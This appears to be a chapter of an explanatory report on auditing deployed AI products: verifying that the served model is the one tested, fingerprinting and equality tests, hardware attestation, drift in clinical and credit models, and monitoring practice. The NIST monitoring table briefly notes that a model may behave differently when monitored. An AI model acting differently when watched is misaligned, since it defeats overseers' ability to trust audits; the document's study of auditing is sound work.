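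AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall, whereas many finished products look up documents before they answer and can still distort what they find. The data site Voronoi reports that the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, found that AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of the cases it evaluated. The evaluation dates from 2025 or earlier, so the figure may not hold for today's assistants. It also cannot be compared with a hallucination rate, because it covers all the answers evaluated, not just the questions that an assistant failed to answer correctly.

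## Checking that the running model is the one that was tested

Talenteria says it has moved its recruitment software to a newer family of models since Privacy International tested it. If so, nobody knows whether the inconsistency in its scores has disappeared, lessened or worsened. An audit describes one system at one time, so its result can't be relied on after the model changes. A new model may have different biases, and an unchanged cutoff may select different people, as in the example of a switch from DeepSeek to MiniMax.

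Customers often do not learn that a deployed model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators assess a model once and then assume the provider keeps serving it, although users have no practical way to check.

### How a running model changes

Announced updates are the easiest to handle, because the auditor knows when to repeat the tests. Many providers also sell "version-pinned" endpoints, which are addresses that should always serve the same model version.

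Providers sometimes update deployed models without notice. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and detected 37 changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The rate ranged from 0.8 changes per endpoint per year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. A model's standing instructions can also change. In three incidents in 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other.

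Providers can also compress a model to save money. Quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 16, so the model needs less memory. The average loss of quality can be tiny. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and a compressed copy scored 77.8%. But the compressed model could still give a different result for an applicant close to the cutoff.

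A more serious change is model substitution, in which the provider sends some or all requests to a cheaper model under the advertised name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. It identified 17 such services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint check, which tries to identify a model from statistical patterns in its answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash was right 83.8% of the time through Google's own service and about 37% of the time through the resellers.

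Lower accuracy shows that a service differs from the official one, but the cause could be something other than a substituted model, such as an unstable connection. The researchers therefore reported evidence of substitution only when a fingerprint matched a specific other model, and even then they did not claim to know the operator's intent.

### Serving faults at Anthropic

A provider can also run the right model badly by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse that August and September.

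On August 5, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 made the error more common, and it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had persistent problems while others noticed nothing.

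The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was in a compiler, the software that prepares code to run on a particular chip, and could remove the most probable next word from the model's options.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. They also caused different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, and it promised to run quality checks continuously on its live systems.

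An auditor who checked only the model's name would have found nothing wrong. Test questions might not have helped much at first either, because only 0.8% of requests were affected. A test of 250 requests would have included about two affected ones on average, and perhaps none if they all went to a server that was working correctly.

### Model equality testing

If the advertised model is open-weight, an auditor can download a trusted copy, run it and compare its answers with the service's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test.

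The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the running model and the tested one. The main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with about ten answers per prompt from each source. Because wording varies from run to run, the auditor compares the two sets of answers as a whole.

To measure similarity, the auditor lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they match. The distance between the two sets is then

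distance = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the suspect set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two trusted answers match at 10% of positions on average, two suspect answers match at 12%, and a trusted answer and a suspect answer match at 9%. The distance is 0.10 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.04. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

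The auditor then must check whether chance could explain a distance of 0.04. One way is to mix all the answers, divide them at random into two new sets and calculate the distance again. After doing this 1,000 times, the auditor knows what distances to expect when there is no real difference. If only three of the random divisions give a distance of 0.04 or more, the p-value is about 0.003.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected an altered model, such as a compressed one, about three times in four. Cai and colleagues later found that the test did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from a compressed copy.

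In the summer of 2024, the Stanford researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. They accepted two common levels of precision and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven did, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, another company's model, did.

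This was the first result of its kind, but it may no longer describe those endpoints, since providers have had more than two years to change them. It showed that the answers differed but did not establish why. Liang is also a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

### One-word fingerprints

Comparing whole passages takes a lot of text. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses one-word answers instead. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, language models strongly favor certain numbers. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53.

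Bruckner gave 165 models ten simple tasks, such as naming a random city or a favourite colour, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models answered each of the 40 prompts 30 times, and the whole study cost $34.44. A model's fingerprint is how often it gave each answer to each prompt.

To compare two fingerprints, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of answers overlap. It is 0 if the models give every answer equally often and 1 if they have no answers in common. For one prompt, the formula is

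JSD = H(A and B combined) − [H(A) + H(B)] ÷ 2

where H is entropy, a measure in bits of how unpredictable the answers are. Suppose model A always says 42, and model B says 42 half the time and 47 the other half. A's entropy is 0 and B's is 1. Combining them equally gives 75% for 42 and 25% for 47, which has an entropy of 0.81. The divergence is therefore 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31. Bruckner averaged this over all the prompts.

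Two halves of the same model's answers had a median divergence of 0.14, compared with 0.46 for answers from different models. The auditor has to choose the divergence above which models count as different. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of substitutes. This equal error rate rose to 10.6% with only eight prompts and about 120 requests.

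A test with a 7.3% error rate is useful for screening many services, but a flag from it is not enough to conclude that a particular service is running the wrong model. If 20 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the test would flag about 19 of them, along with about 72 endpoints that served the right one. The error rate may be higher in practice, because Bruckner's genuine cases compared a model's answers with others collected in the same period from the same mix of providers.

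Some models were available from more than one provider, which gave 34 pairs of supposedly identical models. Ten of these pairs diverged by more than the cutoff, which was the 5th percentile of the distances between different models. A pair could exceed this cutoff and still be closer than most pairs of different models, so Bruckner overstates the result in writing that the ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI, for example, had a divergence of 0.39, below the median of 0.46 for different models. The largest divergence was 0.72, for a small Llama model offered by Cloudflare and Parasail. Bruckner notes that updates, permitted compression or stored answers could explain such differences, and does not accuse any provider of fraud.

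### A test for resellers

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a similar test for companies that resell access to other developers' models. The auditor asks the model five questions, each requiring a choice from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. The auditor first collects 1,000 answers to each question from a trusted source, usually the developer's own API, and can reuse them in later audits. Each audit needs only 50 answers per question from the reseller, or 250 requests in total.

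For each question, a chi-squared test compares how often the two sources gave each answer and produces a p-value. The auditor then combines the five p-values with a formula that gives most weight to the strongest evidence:

T = average of tan[π × (0.5 − p)]

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T) ÷ π

Suppose four questions show no difference, with p-values of 0.5, and a fifth has a p-value of 0.001. The combined p-value is 0.005, so the fifth question alone is enough to flag the reseller. Averaging the p-values would give 0.4 and hide the difference.

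The researchers took 16 recent models and tried all 240 pairings of an advertised model with a different model served in its place. For the four advertised models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus a one-time cost of $0.06 to $0.96 for the trusted answers.

The 99.5% figure is good evidence that the test detects a complete swap, but weak evidence about its false alarm rate. Only one in 16 of its cases was an honest reseller, so a false alarm rate of 5% would lower the figure by just 0.3 points. None of the 16 models was a compressed copy of another, and such copies are harder to tell apart from the original.

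A reseller might instead reroute only some requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, designed a test called IRIS for this case. It asks for random numbers or strings and looks for answers that the advertised model almost never gives. The chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − share of requests rerouted × share of the substitute's answers that are revealing)ᵐ

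where m is the number of requests. If a reseller reroutes 10% of requests and half of the substitute's answers are revealing, 60 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In experiments that mixed real answers from two models, IRIS detected 30% rerouting in 85% of cases using 80 requests. That average leaves out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, whose answers were too similar for the test to work well.

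### Honest differences that look like substitution

The main difficulty for all these tests is that the same model can give different answers for legitimate reasons. Rounding varies between graphics chips and between serving programs, and providers choose their own settings and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). Cai and colleagues turned off random word choice and sent 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, and the two sets of outputs never matched exactly.

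Miao and colleagues changed the settings on four models without changing the models themselves. When they added instructions, for example to answer in lower case or in a particular data format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% under every minor change.

Whether such a result is a false alarm depends on the claim the auditor is checking. If a reseller promises only a particular model, a new system prompt does not break that promise. But if an audit covered a résumé screener with specific instructions, the auditor needs to know if those instructions change.

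Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, measured the problem for coding agents, whose providers often adjust settings. They ran six existing tests on honest services that used Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations, and every test wrongly flagged at least one configuration. When the provider switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, three tests, including model equality testing and IRIS, rejected the service every time. In its designers' own experiments, IRIS was mostly unaffected by changes in randomness settings, but that robustness evidently does not extend to switching off reasoning.

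With Lu and colleagues' own evidence, comparing services with a single default configuration led to false accusations in 23.7% of audits on average. Quadrupling the amount of data raised this to 37.0%, because a changed setting causes a real difference, which a larger sample detects more easily. Tolerating larger differences did not work either, because some honest configurations were further from the default than altered copies of the model were.

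One solution is to agree in advance which configurations the provider may use. The auditor runs the genuine model in each configuration, compares the service with each, and rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration is consistent with all the evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced false accusations from 68.6% to 1.4%. The finished method also separated substitutes from honest services better than any of the six earlier tests, though it missed some models made by blending the genuine one with a close relative. An honest provider could still fail if it used a configuration missing from the agreed list. Model equality testing had already used a simple version of this idea by accepting two levels of precision.

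Another approach is to compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues send it the letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the possible next words. These fluctuate slightly, so the researchers use a statistical test to check whether the averages have changed. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers.

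An auditor who has just tested a product mainly needs to know whether it has changed since. Comparing its outputs over time can help answer that, though it cannot show that the service was originally running the right model. A résumé screener may not accept a short prompt like "x", but the auditor can submit the same set of résumés repeatedly on the day of the audit, keep the scores, and later check whether new scores for those résumés follow the same pattern.

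A provider may adapt to tests it knows about. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that methods relying only on a model's outputs are often not robust to realistic forms of model substitution.

### Records and proofs from the provider

Instead of inferring the model from its answers, an auditor can ask the provider for evidence.

| Evidence | What it shows | Whom the auditor has to trust |
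|---|---|---|
| Outside test | Whether the answers resemble those from a reference | Whoever supplies the reference |
| Version identifier | Which model the provider says it is running | The provider |
| Signed model file | That the file has not changed since someone signed it | The signer, and the provider to load that file |
| Hardware attestation | Which software and model files a protected server loaded | The chip maker, and whoever confirms that those files are the tested ones |
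| Cryptographic proof | That a computation used a particular model correctly | The proof method, and whoever links that model to the tested one |

A version identifier is easy to add and helps an honest provider keep track of updates, but it doesn't prove which model is running. A signed model file gives stronger evidence. The developer calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key. An auditor can then confirm that a file is the one the developer released, but not that the provider's servers are using it.

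Hardware attestation lets an auditor check that the running model is the one that was tested. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the server's operator cannot secretly alter. The hardware hashes the software and model files and signs a report of the hashes. The auditor compares these with the hashes recorded during the audit, so the developer of a closed model does not have to reveal it. Cai and colleagues consider this the most robust defence against model substitution, provided that someone publishes or verifies the correct hashes and outsiders can inspect the serving software.

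The slowdown appears manageable. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one graphics chip with 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced about 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to begin an answer. They did not measure the larger models that many products use.

Cryptographic proofs do not rely on special hardware, but they have been slow. Gao, Liang and Guestrin cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model far smaller than any current chatbot. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a proof-based method that needs less computation and keeps the model confidential. It can also address overbilling, in which a provider charges for more text than the model processed, and which cannot be detected from the answers.

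Attestation covers only what runs inside the protected area. If a résumé screener's cutoff is stored elsewhere, the vendor could change it without affecting the attestation report. Attestation also does not show that approved software works properly. Anthropic's compiler bug could have occurred on a server with the correct model and a valid report, so an auditor would still need to test the model's answers.

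## Measuring performance after release

A product can perform worse in use than in testing, even when it runs the same model an auditor tested. Its users may differ from the people in the test data, its inputs may come in a different form, and staff may work differently once they have the product. Auditors therefore also measure performance on live cases, which is harder than testing because the correct answers often arrive late or never.

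### The Epic sepsis model

One well-known example is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The tool scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a cutoff.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUC is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Researchers at the University of Michigan then carried out an external validation, which tests a model on data from outside its development. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709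 of these cases (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

The two AUC figures differ partly because Epic and the hospital defined sepsis differently, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but didn't use the clinically meaningful definition of sepsis.

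The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. They set the cutoff at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

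| Health system | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Cutoff (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 35 |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, with results consistent with Epic's reported AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. But a hospital can't simply copy another's cutoff. At Michigan, Emory's cutoff of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases. The tool also needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour, and the analysis excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because they began before a blood count was available. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

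The result also depends on whether the auditor evaluates whole hospital stays or individual predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local adjustment on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they judged each stay by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

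The hourly figures are closer to what staff experience, since staff have to respond to each alert as it arrives. The size of the drop may differ elsewhere. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour period.

*From model failure to system harm* notes that false alerts do further damage because clinicians accept fewer alerts the more they repeat. Hospitals often mute alerts temporarily to reduce the burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced useful later ones.

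### Three kinds of drift

Performance can also change over time within a single hospital. Auditors call this drift, and they look for it in a product's inputs, its outputs, and the relation between its predictions and actual outcomes.

Input drift is a change in the data a product receives. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms it developed. One, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, began failing when the clinic bought new CT scanners, which often produced larger images and thinner slices than the algorithm could handle. Without its output, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median time to finish a case rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

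Output drift is a change in a product's outputs, such as the share of patients it flags. It is easy to measure because it requires no ground truth. In another case at Mayo, the weekly number of runs for one algorithm dropped to zero. The label on a type of MRI scan had changed, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. But a change in outputs doesn't always indicate a fault. If more patients arrive with serious infections, a good sepsis tool should raise more alerts.

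A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is often called concept drift. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of new treatment guidelines. If better treatment makes a disease less deadly, a model trained on earlier patients will overestimate the risk of death. Its inputs and outputs may look normal, so an auditor needs to know patients' actual outcomes to detect the problem.

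It is unclear how many deployed products deteriorate. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found declining performance in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but cautions against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will get worse.

### Calculating a drift statistic

The population stability index (PSI), a common measure in credit scoring, compares how people are spread across bands of a score or another input at two points in time. For each band, the auditor calculates

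(share now − share at testing) × ln(share now ÷ share at testing)

where ln is the natural logarithm, and then adds up the results. Suppose a lender sorts its applicants into three bands by credit score:

| Credit score | Share at testing | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 45% | 0.203 |
| Middle | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |

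*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) treats any value above 0.25 as meaningful drift, so these applicants would trigger an alarm. But the lender's predictions may be as good as ever. If people in each band still repay at the same rates, each score still indicates the same risk, and the lender simply has more risky applicants.

The index can also miss a serious problem. Suppose the shares stay at 20%, 50% and 30%, but a recession doubles the default rate in every band. The PSI is zero because it doesn't use outcomes, but the lender's predicted default rates are now half the true ones.

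The PSI can also raise false alarms because a single small band can dominate it (*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, 2025). A band that grows from 0.5% of applicants to 8% adds 0.21 to the PSI. A significance test would not fix this, because lenders' samples are often so large that even tiny changes are statistically significant (*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, 2023).

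### Five years of a risk score for veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate which of its more than 5 million primary care patients are likely to be hospitalised or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one version of it to patient records from each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared the scores with outcomes the following March. They counted the top 10% of scores as high risk.

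| Scores from December | Hospitalised or died | High-risk ratings that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 89.9% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 89.8% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 90.0% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 89.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because most veterans were at low risk and the algorithm rated them correctly. But high-risk ratings became less reliable. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the algorithm wrongly rated about 18,300 more veterans as high risk at the 2020 false positive rate than it would have at the 2016 rate.

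A short calculation shows what happened:

share of high-risk ratings that are correct = share of cases caught × outcome rate ÷ share of people rated high risk

The share of flagged veterans who had the outcome fell from about 18% in 2016 (48.4% × 3.76% ÷ 10%) to about 14% in 2020 (47.8% × 2.97% ÷ 10%). The algorithm caught nearly the same share of cases in both years, but the outcome had become rarer and the algorithm still put 10% of veterans in the high-risk group. An auditor who monitored only the share of people flagged would have seen no change.

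Kolla and colleagues also found marked shifts in 19 inputs, including hospital admissions and telehealth use. But when they retrained the algorithm without the inputs they linked to drift, its performance declined just as much. A large PSI for one of those inputs would therefore have been a poor guide to what needed fixing.

The COVID-19 pandemic, which the researchers associate with the drift, is unlikely to explain all of it. Most of the fall in the outcome rate occurred in the 90 days after the December 2019 scores, and that period was largely over before the pandemic disrupted US hospitals in mid-March. Changes in data quality or diagnostic criteria can also alter a recorded outcome rate.

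### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The veterans study needed only 90 days of follow-up. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and by then it may have replaced the model.

The lender can calculate how many approved borrowers repaid, but not how many rejected applicants would have repaid. An employer has the same problem. In the earlier example of 100 job applicants, the screener passed 32 people, 24 of whom were qualified. The employer could eventually learn this by watching them work, but it would not learn that 6 of the 68 rejected applicants were also qualified. It could therefore measure the screener's precision but not its miss rate. A screener that wrongly rejected many more people could look just as good in the employer's records.

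A product can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 25 of these cases, so only 15 patients deteriorate. The tool's precision appears to be 15%, although 40% of its warnings were right. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* and found that a tool appeared worse the more harm it prevented. A hospital that relied on the measured precision might abandon a tool that was helping patients.

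The bias can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. In the test of Epic's new version, the definition of sepsis included a doctor's orders for antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert could prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version was introduced. The Boston study avoided the problem because staff did not see the tool's scores.

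### Partial remedies

One remedy is to check a random sample of the cases that nobody would otherwise review. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists do this for X-rays that an AI system has reported as normal without them, since relying on people to report errors would probably miss too many. If radiologists check n X-rays and find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. Finding no errors in 300 X-rays would therefore rule out an error rate above about 1%, but not one of 0.5%.

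A lender could do something similar by approving a small random sample of applicants whom it would normally reject. It would learn how many repay, but it would lose money on those who don't. In medicine, a hospital could withhold a tool's output for randomly chosen patients, so that its warnings can't affect their care. Ansari and colleagues note that this becomes ethically difficult once doctors rely on the tool. They propose estimating statistically what would have happened without it. Their method recovered the correct figures in simulations, but using it in practice requires knowing how well the treatment works and accounting for everything that affects both who gets treated and how they fare.

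In delayed scoring, the operator saves each prediction and scores it once the outcome is known. This works when outcomes arrive late, but not when they never arrive. To get an earlier warning, the operator can use an outcome that arrives sooner. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking a model of 30-day survival against survival at five days. This check gives an early warning only if the problem also affects the earlier outcome.

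A chatbot's answers often can't be checked against a later outcome, so someone has to judge them. People can grade a random sample of conversations, but this is slow and expensive, and the conversations may contain private information. Surveying users is cheaper, but the responses are less representative. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST said people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

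Companies can also have another model grade the conversations, which lets them check far more. The grader makes mistakes too, so people need to grade a random sample of the same conversations to estimate its error rates. The auditor can then correct the result:

true rate of bad answers = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the grader flags 8% of conversations, and the human check shows that it flags 5% of good conversations and misses 20% of bad ones. The corrected rate of bad conversations is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.05), or 4%, half the flagged rate. In 1,000 conversations, the grader would flag 32 bad ones and 48 good ones.

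The correction is sensitive to errors in the human check. If the grader's false positive rate were 7% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be only 1.4%. The grader's error rates can also change when the company updates the grader or the chatbot, so people have to repeat the check.

Pan and colleagues point out that failure reports don't give a rate unless the operator also records how much people used the product. Even if the count is reliable, twenty complaints could come from a thousand conversations or a million.

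### What NIST found about monitoring

Rao and colleagues' report for NIST, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three 2025 workshops and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories. The table gives one difficulty for each category, either raised by workshop participants or found in the literature.

| Category | What the operator monitors | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
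| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Good ground truth is often missing |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and whether its outputs are clear and of high quality | Usage data may not reveal what users wanted |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | A model may behave differently when monitored |
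| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Rules are complex and vary between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Few established measures of benefit exist |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop participants' discussion than of the papers' content. Rao and colleagues suggest this could mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

Participants said they lacked trusted standards for methods and that it was often unclear what to measure. They also asked how to set a baseline and how large a change should trigger action.

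Information sharing is poor because each company sees only part of the system. A model's developer may not know how customers use it, while a customer often can't see how the model works. Participants said companies had little incentive to report incidents, and privacy commitments can prevent them from sharing logs even when they want to.

Participants also described difficulty hiring qualified experts and training existing employees, and one warned that a shortage of expertise could lead to "blind spots and overconfidence". Human reviewers may be unable to keep up as a product gains users, but participants had no settled answer on how to combine human review with automated grading.

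These findings list practitioners' concerns, so they don't show how many companies monitor their products or how well. The literature review also covers only papers released by June 2025. The open questions even include how monitoring relates to auditing, and one participant asked what the difference was.

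## Access, sample size and the auditor's independence

The staff who monitor a product can usually read its logs, but an outside auditor has to find each piece of evidence or negotiate access to it. Every source leaves some questions unanswered, and a small sample leaves more. The audited company often controls access, which gives it a way to influence the findings.

### Where the evidence comes from

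| Source | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | How the finished product treats invented cases | How often real users have the same problem |
| Purchased access | How a model responds to thousands of controlled inputs | How a product with its own instructions and filters responds |
| Donated user data | What some real users received | What people who didn't volunteer received |
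| Company logs | What the product did in every recorded case | Anything the company didn't record or hand over |
| Documents and interviews | How the product should work and who is responsible for it | Whether the running product works that way |
| Inspection of the model | Something of how the model reaches its outputs | What staff and other software do with those outputs |

Privacy International's trial accounts were enough to reveal Talenteria's inconsistent rejections, but not to show how many real applicants those rejections affected. A company's terms of service may also forbid invented accounts.

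Auditors can cheaply send a model many controlled inputs by buying API access. But the finished product may behave differently from the model, an objection OpenAI raised after Convovo's election test. The provider can also withdraw access. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost its access to Claude without warning and could appeal only through a Google Form.

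Donated data comes from real use, as in the Algorithms+Elections Project's test of ChatGPT through users' own accounts. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and some people have nothing to donate, such as a job applicant who was rejected without seeing a score or a reason.

Company logs can cover many people, as the pymetrics records did, but they may lack details such as applicants' race. Documents and interviews can explain what logs leave out, such as why an employer chose a particular cutoff. But if a manual requires recruiters to review every rejection, the auditor still has to check the logs to see whether they do. Inspecting the model is of little help if the fault is in the software that reads the résumés.

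### How many people a test needs

Whatever the source, the auditor needs enough cases to detect a gap if there is one. The chance of detecting it is the test's power, and auditors commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. For two groups of equal size, the approximate number needed is

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] ÷ (s₁ − s₂)²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates the auditor wants to tell apart, 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power.

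For selection rates of 50% and 40%, the part in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and the squared gap is 0.01. The required sample is 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group. A slightly more exact version of the formula, which matches the z-test described earlier, gives about 390.

For rates of 5% and 4%, the same calculation gives about 6,700 people per group. The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases, but the second test needs about 17 times as many people. A gap ten times smaller would normally require 100 times as many people, but selection rates near zero vary less from sample to sample, which offsets much of the increase. If an employer shortlisted about 5% of applicants and received 1,000 applications a year, half from each group, it would need more than 13 years of records.

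In the earlier example, a sample of 100 men and 100 women gave only about a 30% chance of detecting a true gap of ten points, so the lack of a significant result was weak evidence that the screener was fair.

An auditor who writes the inputs can manage with fewer submissions. In a paired test, the two candidates have identical qualifications, so differences between people add no noise. Suppose only the man gets a yes in 15% of pairs and only the woman does in 5%. The gap is again ten points, but about 155 pairs, or 310 submissions, are enough for 80% power, instead of about 780 submissions.

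### Choosing each query by what came before

An auditor can also use fewer queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers. Hartmann and colleagues tested one such method, BAFA, which estimates how much a model's AUC differs between two groups. AUC is the measure of ranking accuracy used for the sepsis tools.

The auditor starts with a large pool of texts whose correct answers and groups are known, and sends a small, varied selection to the product. The auditor then trains two small language models to reproduce the product's scores within a set tolerance, one with the largest gap between groups that still fits those scores and the other with the smallest. The product's true gap should lie between the two.

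Next, the auditor sends the product the texts on which the two small models disagree most, since those answers should narrow the range fastest. The auditor repeats these steps until the range is narrow enough. The table compares how many queries this method and stratified sampling took. Stratified sampling picks texts at random within each group.

| Product tested | Allowed error in the gap | Adaptive queries | Stratified sampling |
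|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detector with bias added on purpose | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech detector with bias added on purpose | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, a factor of 41, comes from a detector that the researchers deliberately made very biased. The fivefold saving on GPT-4.1-mini is a better guide to commercial products. At the looser tolerance of 0.05, the saving on GPT-4.1-mini was small, and an error that large could completely hide the true gap, which was between about 0.02 and 0.045. Adaptive querying also did worse than the simpler methods for roughly the first 100 queries.

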